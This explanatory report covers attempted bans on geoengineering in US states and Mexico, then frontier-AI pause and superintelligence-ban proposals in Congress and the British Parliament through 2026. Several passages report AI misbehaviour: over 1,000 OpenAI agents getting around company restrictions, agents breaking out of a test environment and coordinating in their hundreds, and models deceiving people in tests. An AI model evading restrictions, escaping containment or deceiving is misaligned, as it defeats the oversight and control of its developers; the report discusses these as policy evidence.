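Most of the bills stalled or died, according to *Beyond the Ban* by SRM360, a non-profit that tracks them. Committees stopped many. In February 2026, a South Dakota committee voted 7 to 3 to defer a felony bill to the 41st legislative day (BillTrack50, 2026). This is the state's customary way to kill a bill, because the session does not last 41 days. In 2025, Arizona's bills died in committee, and Iowa's left committee but never reached a full vote, SRM360 reported.

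Cloud seeding was an obstacle in the West, where farmers and water agencies want the extra rain and snow. Hester and Segall name five states that had both active cloud-seeding programmes and proposed bans: Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. None of them enacted a ban, and the three states that did had no programmes. This pattern is weak evidence that the programmes prevented bans, because three states picked at random from the 50 would all fall outside the nine with programmes about 54% of the time. Bills also failed in many states without programmes, so other obstacles must have mattered too.

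Broadly drafted bills drew avoidable opposition. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 449* (2026) would have repealed the state's entire weather modification act, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2656* would have let officials call on the National Guard to enforce a ban on cloud seeding. Cost was another problem. A fiscal note, the official estimate of a bill's cost, put one Wyoming proposal at half a million dollars a year for the environment department to "monitor airspace". Florida's analysts called the cost of their state's bill "indeterminate", so opponents there had no figure to quote.

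### Wyoming's House Bill 12

Wyoming's House Bill 12 started with some advantages. A committee that works between sessions brought it forward, and its drafters had tried to deal with the main practical objection. The Wyoming Legislature's *HB0012* (2026) exempted cloud seeding authorised by law, snowmaking, firefighting and anything state environmental law expressly allows. It otherwise barred the deliberate release of "atmospheric contaminants" by aircraft, drones, balloons, rockets, artillery or space platforms.

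The bill reached the House in February 2026, during a short session reserved mainly for the budget, when any other bill needs a two-thirds vote to be introduced. The House voted 24 to 38, short of the 42 votes required from its 62 members. The Republican Tom Kelly argued that trying to affect global geoengineering from the smallest state was a lot of work for "minimal results", Wyoming Public Media (2026) reported. The bill failed before any committee could amend it in that session.

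The bill fell well short of a simple majority, so it would have failed even without the two-thirds rule. Its exemption for cloud seeding evidently did not win over enough members. A nonbinding companion resolution asking Congress to act did better, with 33 votes to 29, and could have gone forward in an ordinary session. At least nine members were therefore willing to ask Congress for a ban but not to introduce one in Wyoming.

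Wyoming's campaigners had more success in 2025 by targeting state funding. Their bills failed that year too, but they ended the state's aerial cloud seeding and its funding for ground operations. As with the federal rider on embryo editing, they succeeded through the budget rather than a standalone bill.

### Three versions in New Hampshire

New Hampshire's House considered three measures in the same session: a full ban (Citizens Count, *HB 1618 (2026)*, 2026), a narrower restriction (Citizens Count, *HB 1128 (2026)*, 2026; New Hampshire General Court, *HB1128*, 2026) and a non-binding resolution (New Hampshire General Court, *HR35*, 2026).

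| Text | What it would do | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 1618 | Prohibit solar geoengineering, cloud seeding and similar releases | Killed | Did not reach it |
| HB 1128 | Allow weather modification only in a declared drought emergency, after environmental review and public notice | Committee 15–1 in favour; passed with an amendment on 5 February | Hearing on 21 April; tabled on 14 May |
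| HR 35 | Urge a prohibition, without legal force | Committee tied 10–10; motion to table failed 153–166; adopted with an amendment | Not needed |

Narrowing the ban won over nearly all of the House committee, but the bill also had to pass the second chamber, where it died. The resolution was more divisive, probably because it urged a full prohibition, but it passed because it needed only one chamber's approval.

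### The federal bill and Mexico's announcement

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, introduced the Clear Skies Act in the US House in 2025. The bill would make weather modification and geoengineering federal crimes. Congress held a hearing that September called "Playing God with the Weather", according to Open Skies, but the bill has not become law. Greene left Congress in January 2026, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

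In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying a small amount of sulphur dioxide from Baja California without asking permission. Mexico's environment ministry responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, citing the precautionary principle and the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 decision. The announcement was a press statement, not a decree or regulation, and no law putting it into effect appears to have followed. It made the government's position clear to companies planning launches, but it set no penalty, and a later government could change the policy without repealing anything.

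### Whether it is worth banning what nobody does

Critics call the state bans symbolic. The Federation of American Scientists says Florida could claim the same success by banning rocks from floating. Hester and Segall note that Florida has documented no violations and that nobody had applied to modify the weather there in 68 years of licensing.

Supporters can reply that a ban is easiest before anyone depends on the activity, as Heyns argued about autonomous weapons. Solar geoengineering is rare but, unlike chemtrails, it exists. The number of companies exploring it is growing, and investors are backing at least one, Stardust, in the hope that governments will eventually pay for cooling. The federation itself cites a count of 14 outdoor experiments completed, cancelled or planned between 2008 and 2028, of which researchers have completed only three.

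The reply explains well why bans passed where they did, but it defends their effects less convincingly. Particles released in the stratosphere spread around the world, so Florida can prevent launches from its territory but not the effects of launches elsewhere. A national ban or a treaty would fit the argument better. The state laws also have drawbacks, including monthly airport reports and, in Florida, the loss of the environment department's authority to study weather modification. And if a company offers jobs in ten years, a simple majority can repeal the ban.

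Garcia hoped a law would settle the chemtrail question, but that has not happened either. Florida found no violations in the first year, yet Louisiana extended its ban to aircraft fuel and The GeoFight began raising money. People who believe in a secret programme can take the lack of violations as proof that the authorities are hiding it.

Hester and Segall propose that states require permits, with public notice and a hearing, for stratospheric releases above a set size, and exempt modelling, laboratory work and tiny releases. Under their model bill for Texas, unauthorised deployment would still be a felony. Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough took a similar approach on 20 October 2026, when it voted to require permits for weather modification and climate interventions after the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker surprised residents with tests in the town of Homer.

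Segall's *Climate Permitting Works* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls this a world first. At most, the combination is new, since Florida licensed weather modification from 1957 until it passed its ban. The borough also asked Alaska's legislature to consider either prohibiting unauthorised interventions or regulating them with permits.

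## Frontier AI in the United States: from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 superintelligence bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that developers use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

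The letter's demands were modest compared with those of later proposals, since companies could have kept selling their existing products and doing most of their research. But "more powerful than GPT-4" was a poor boundary, because OpenAI had not published the model's size and there was no agreed way to measure power. The letter also did not explain what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months.

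No major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Congress held hearings, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer invited executives, researchers and union leaders to closed forums. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing developers of the most advanced models. None of this produced a law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs to the government but did not stop any, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

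### The moratorium on state laws

The first AI moratorium to come close to passing Congress would have halted state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republican governors and state attorneys general, objected that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state ones.

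The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz of Texas turned the prohibition into a condition on broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut the ten years to five and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strike the clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

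The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike the clause once it was clear that the clause would fail. But the episode is unusual among reformulations, because each concession seems to have left the clause with fewer supporters. The attempted compromise still lacked any federal standard, which was what critics disliked most.

CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had made that criticism in June, when he urged lawmakers to write transparency rules instead of a decade-long freeze. Republicans tried again in late 2025 but failed to attach a similar clause to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and putting some states' broadband funds at risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he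 still needed Congress.

The idea then came back as one half of a bargain. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had sought a Democratic partner for months before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to a joint draft, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. The draft would have overridden some state laws for three years and created federal duties for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

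### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second, much shorter appeal. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last at least until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Richard Branson, according to the reference article *Superintelligence ban*. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also signed.

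The 2025 statement used the word "prohibition", but its proposal was a moratorium, because it named conditions for ending the halt. Those conditions nearly match the ones the gene-editing summit set in 2015 for heritable editing, and they share the same weakness, since no named body would decide when scientists or the public agreed. The 2023 letter asked for a short halt on the next generation of models, while the 2025 statement would have allowed that generation and stopped something further off, perhaps for decades. This made the statement easier to sign for people who use and like current AI, but harder to turn into law, because legislators would have to define a system that nobody had built.

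### Halting data centres

On 25 March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws protecting the public from AI's dangers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Sanders's office, calls it "a reasonable pause" in the development of AI to keep humanity safe. The findings in the office's draft text of the bill, S. 4214 in the Senate, open with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. The bill also cites the 2023 letter.

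The conditions for ending the halt reach far beyond catastrophe. The laws must keep dangerous AI products off the market and protect workers and privacy. According to the sponsors' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), they must also ensure that:

- data centres do not raise household energy bills or worsen climate change
- residents can approve or reject a local project
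- builders use union labour
- developers receive no taxpayer subsidies

This list gives environmentalists, unions and people worried about extinction each a reason to support the bill. It also makes the halt hard to end, because a law that dealt only with dangerous models would not be enough. Congress can easily check whether it has passed a law, but it has passed few on AI. A company could also still train a dangerous model in its existing data centers. This paragraph describes the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as introduced, and the bill does not appear to have left committee.

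State legislators got further with narrower versions. By February 2026 they had filed moratorium bills in at least six states: Georgia, Maryland, New York, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia. They argued mostly about electricity prices, water and land, not superintelligence. In April Maine's legislature passed a halt on large data centres until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it, objecting that it did not exempt a project planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Legislators did not override her. With that exemption, the bill might have become the first statewide halt in the United States. Wyoming's geoengineering bill exempted the existing industry and still failed. The difference may be that Maine's bill already had a majority and needed only the governor's signature.

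### What the Sanders and Casar bill would halt

According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had got around the company's restrictions and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover it. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, cited this incident when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

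The bill combines a moratorium on advanced AI with a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence either by general ability or as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

The first definition, of superintelligence, seems to have changed in the three weeks before the unveiling. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sen. Sanders's office issued with the announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's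 president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI. The summary's wording could therefore have outlawed a product already on sale, while the wording Stan describes leaves more room for argument.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to watch, which would be a milder rule than a ban. If Casar's account is right, the permanent ban might cover much more than its title suggests, because researchers have already caught existing models deceiving people in tests. A court would have to decide how much deception counts.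 Still, an inspector can test for these traits, whereas a test for superintelligence itself would come too late to be useful.

The moratorium covers systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations and would take effect immediately. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that GPT-4 took about twice that amount, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than 30 models of that scale. The bill therefore sets roughly the same limit as the 2023 letter, but states it as a number of operations, which a company can calculate. Like the cap that Finke examined, the threshold would become less useful as algorithms improved.

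A licensing system would replace the halt once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. An advisory board of experts would assist the department, which would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

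Staffing is a strange condition for ending a pause. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, and one who disliked it could fill them quickly and sign weak rules. Neither outcome would depend on whether AI had become safer. The condition does avoid the difficulty with the 2025 statement, because people can see whether a department exists and has published rules.

No Republican sponsored the bill when it was unveiled. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, although Sanders had just attended a conference on the subject with Bannon and other Republicans. The bill does not appear to have received a hearing or a vote by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes.

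Some people who share the sponsors' fears also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies, however, endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

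### Milder bills and the White House

Members of Congress had many less drastic bills to choose from. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, another group introduced the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, which relies on voluntary standards, according to Common Dreams. Sen. Blackburn had her own proposal. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users and quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI. A December 2025 outline from her office added a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced systems for risks such as loss of control, but none of these measures would halt development.

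Most people in Congress treated the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as the leading safety measure. Obernolte, Trahan and their co-sponsors took it out of their wider draft and introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The proposal with the best prospects in 2026 therefore included the outside audits that the 2023 pause letter had demanded, but not the pause itself.

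Even this version moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with transparency, incident-reporting and audit rules, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Sources said that only a proposal by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, had a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

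Trump was the largest obstacle to a moratorium. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he still opposed regulation in mid-September, and the following week he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His team had been divided in May, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. His former AI adviser David Sacks wanted little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter controls on the most advanced models, and his chief of staff Susie Wiles favoured letting the government preview new models voluntarily. The order Trump eventually signed did not make review mandatory (Quartz, 2026). Passing a moratorium over his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and no AI safety bill had yet shown majority support in either.

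### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

Anthropic had seemed to want more than the White House did. Quartz reported that in June 2026 the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to give the government authority to block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that any override of state law should be "surgical". Its full framework (Anthropic, 2026) listed evaluator licensing among the tasks that a federal law might take over.

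In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. It kept the power to block a model but made it very hard to use. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

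Evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence, and the laboratory they examined could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not defer to either Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

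One reason to involve a judge is that an agency that can stop a company's main product at will can also use that power to punish a company the president dislikes. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a firm that the executive branch has already targeted. A hearing before a suspension protects against such punishment, but a judge could instead review the suspension after it took effect, which would protect the company without leaving the model running while the case is heard. Proof that a disaster is imminent may also come too late to prevent one, particularly if the model has already escaped.

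The Sanders and Casar bill would therefore bar anyone from developing an advanced system until the government allows it, whereas Anthropic's draft would let every system go ahead until the government proves its case.

| Proposal | What stops | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | Training of models beyond GPT-4 | Six months or more, while developers write safety protocols |
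| Statement on superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Data-centre bill (March 2026) | Building and upgrading AI data centres | New laws on safety, jobs, energy and local consent |
| Sanders and Casar bill (September 2026) | Superintelligence for good; advanced AI for a time | For advanced AI, a staffed department with rules in force |
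| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | One model, if a court agrees | No general halt to end |

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The company's wishes matter more than those of most lobbyists. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill on hold.

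### Company leaders who would stop if others did

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of frontier AI, but the draft also left this out. Cimino explained that such ideas were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that a circulated bill is a request, and that lawmakers would take the draft as a sign of what the company was willing to accept.

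In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, and in February Amodei said he was in favour of trying to slow down on similar terms. Sanders's office also collected the companies' older promises. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its technology advanced faster than its ability to operate safely, Meta had made a similar commitment, and Anthropic had pledged in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

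A federal statute would meet half of the leaders' condition, because it would bind every company in the United States at once. Executives who sincerely want a pause but fear losing customers to an American rival ought to welcome such a law. The other half would remain unmet because the statute would not bind Chinese companies, and that gives any executive a respectable reason to favour slowing down in general while opposing each bill.

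### The race with China and the problem of checking

Trump made the simplest version of the race argument when he told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry regulates itself according to its own appetite for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the fear that China would catch up.

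The sponsors have better replies. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, and would make export controls part of the policy. Sanders urged Trump to raise the subject with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". If the American lead is as large as Trump says, the country can delay somewhat while it negotiates and still be ahead, although a pause with no maximum length could erase any lead.

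The strength of the race argument depends on whether the winner could control what it had built. If it could, falling behind would be a serious loss, and a one-sided halt on advanced models would be risky. Without that control, being first would bring no advantage, and a ban on superintelligence would give up nothing worth having. The argument is therefore much stronger against the bill's temporary pause, which covers ordinary commercial models, than against its permanent ban. Trump's version assumes that the winner could control superintelligence, which the bill's supporters dispute.

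Critics of a ban also doubt that anyone could verify it, since no precise threshold separates superintelligence from the AI just below it. Supporters, who often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reply that inspectors could check inputs, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and governments can track advanced chips. Checking inputs suits the data-centre bill best, because construction is easy to see, and it suits the pause on models above 10^25 operations fairly well, at least until better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous. For the ban on superintelligence, inspectors would need access to the models themselves, which neither government has offered the other. PauseAI, a campaign group, avoids part of the definitional problem by asking for a halt at today's capabilities.

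### What the polls asked

American polls show broad support for caution, but the size of the majority depends on the wording. In April 2023 YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter warning of profound risks to society, then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69% did. The same month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a more neutral description and found 51% in favour and 25% against. YouGov mentioned the letter's signatories but not its critics, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

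In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines support for a moratorium with support for a ban, and few respondents are likely to object to requiring proof of safety when they are not told of any drawbacks.

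A 2025 Gallup survey asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. This is good evidence that voters would accept slower progress, and it helps explain why a freeze on state laws proved so unpopular. It is weaker evidence of support for the Sanders and Casar bill, because people who want rules that slow AI development may not want the most advanced work to stop.

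## Frontier AI in the British Parliament

On 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill in Washington, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ban on superintelligence in the House of Commons. Labour was in government, but ministers would not support him. Over the next twelve weeks, two parliamentary committees asked for AI laws weaker than the ban, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered something weaker still.

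The first request at Westminster had been for a moratorium. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked how ministers planned to regulate superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that people were still debating its definition and "whether it is achievable", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Three days later Hunt opened a short debate on whether Britain would propose an international moratorium. Lords debates of this type end without a vote. The following week a minister told peers that the government would legislate where necessary "without stifling innovation", Westminster Brief (2026) reports.

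### How ControlAI recruited parliamentarians

Hunt began his speech by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI is a campaign group that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its staff approached parliamentarians one at a time, asking for a private meeting and then for a public statement of support. By May 2025 they had briefed more than 70 members of the Westminster and devolved legislatures, and by December more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Sobel put the number at over 125 when he explained in PoliticsHome why he had joined them.

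A member who thought superintelligence was far off could sign that call because it asked for regulation, not a ban. Just over 70 members signed ControlAI's later letter supporting Sobel's bill, so at most a little over half of the call's supporters signed both.

ControlAI drafted the bill, published the letter and counted the supporters. One objection is that many members heard the case mainly from one side, and that a signature after a private briefing commits a member to much less than a vote does. But backbench MPs have no government lawyers to write their bills, so outside groups often do it, and ministers hear from AI companies just as privately. ControlAI also put its name to the draft, unlike the public relations firm that recruited scientists for the gene drive consultation in 2017. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the group is working with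 legislators in other countries on similar bans.

### What the bill would prohibit

Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under nobody's command. According to its long title, the formal statement of its purpose, his bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" and give the government new powers to monitor and control AI. An MP needs only a title to introduce a bill under the ten-minute rule, and the detail of this one comes from ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

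The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to subvert, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This avoids the comparison with human ability that had caused trouble for Sanders and Casar. But it leaves the hard question of how capable a system must be to meet the definition, because an AI agent that is very good at hacking can already get round some authorities some of the time.

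Most of the draft deals with "precursors", the things a developer would need on the way to superintelligence.

| Precursor | What ministers would have to list | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Specialised computing power | Large suppliers keep a register of customers and report suspicious use |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing weapons and other dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take set precautions so that training does not materially improve these skills |
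| Accelerants | AI systems that carry out AI research with little human direction | Nobody may pursue this intentionally |

These clauses would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. A developer who set out to make a model materially better at autonomous hacking would commit the main offence. A developer whose model became better at it by accident could also be guilty of recklessness, and ignoring the required precautions would be evidence of it. General improvements in a model tend to make it better at hacking. The government's AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A court that read the clauses strictly could therefore stop most frontier training in Britain, although the bill's title mentions only superintelligence.

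The ban on accelerants applies only when AI chooses or shapes the aims or methods of research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could keep using AI to write code and run experiments if its staff gave that approval. If the AI worked much faster than the staff could read, their approval might become a formality.

Individuals could face life imprisonment. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would have to order the model destroyed. ControlAI's drafting was less careful in places. The clause on penalties for ignoring precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one about how often ministers must review the rules, though government lawyers could easily fix this.

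The prohibition has no end date, so it is a ban. The draft would also allow a kind of moratorium on a single company. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months if a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had broken no law. The Home Secretary could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons. Under the draft that Anthropic circulated in Washington, by contrast, the government would first have to convince a court.

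The draft would make the work an offence only if a substantial part of it took place in Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be the company most affected, while OpenAI and Anthropic could continue training models in the United States. The draft tries to make up for this by obliging the government to seek a treaty prohibiting the work worldwide and to hold a ministerial meeting on it every six months. If the treaty never came, Britain would have driven its leading laboratory's most advanced work abroad without making it any safer.

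### The letter and the government's reasons

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists among the signatories 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith. They came from parties that rarely agree, but made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses.

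The government said the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had already decided this by the day Sobel spoke and was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Ministers gave their reasons over the following weeks.

Their usual answer was that existing regulators already supervise most AI "at the point of use", for example when a bank or hospital uses it. Lord Wood gave this answer on 28 September when Goldsmith asked about an international approach to superintelligence (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This does not address the case for the bill. The day before Sobel's speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had described how, over the summer, AI agents broke out of a test environment, reached systems they were not meant to reach and coordinated with one another in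 their hundreds. He said all the incidents arose in testing or development (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026), so no regulator at the point of use would have been involved.

Narayan argued more convincingly in the same statement that security measures the National Cyber Security Centre already recommends, together with thorough monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If so, the summer's events are a reason to make those measures compulsory but weak evidence that Britain needs a ban. Narayan promised to consider clearer or stronger protections through a cyber security code and guidance. But he also conceded that the risk would become significant if AI advanced faster than people's ability to control it, which is what the bill's supporters expect.

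At the Labour conference a few weeks after the bill's introduction, Narayan said Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said this overstated the law. A developer may train on its own or licensed material, and one that copies without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The argument also conflicts with Narayan's statement of 7 September that he wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". A shortage of data centres is no safeguard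 if the government is trying to end it. If superintelligence were already illegal, the government would give up very little by banning it explicitly.

### The second reading and Ben Lake's debate

Sobel's bill was due for second reading on Friday 13 November. Bills like his usually come up after the day's debating time has run out, when one MP calling "Object" is enough to postpone them to another Friday. On 4 July 2025 this happened to bills on regulatory costs, abusive lawsuits and ticket sales, one after another (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

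MPs almost certainly did not debate Sobel's bill on 13 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Either someone objected to the bill or it was postponed. It can come back on another Friday until the session ends, but it would still need government support to get far.

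Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, led the debate. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced it for the evening of 26 October, but it seems to have moved to Thursday 19 November, when time was available for subjects chosen by backbenchers. Lake wanted the government to restrict the development of superintelligent AI, introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems and use the G20 presidency to seek international controls. The call to "restrict" left room for licences or safety tests, so an MP could support Lake without supporting Sobel's ban.

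### What the two committees asked for

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses. The committee agreed its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 9 September, the day after he introduced his bill, and published it on 14 September. The report is mainly about discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress when an automated decision harms someone. Sobel could introduce a bill on his own, but the report needed the support of colleagues from several parties.

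The committee wanted a new AI law and a single independent regulator that could enforce it and evaluate models before their release, according to *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026). Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the law would cover the whole supply chain. Of the 20 recommendations, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) highlights due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. That ban would end an existing use of AI, whereas Sobel's bill targets a system that nobody has built.

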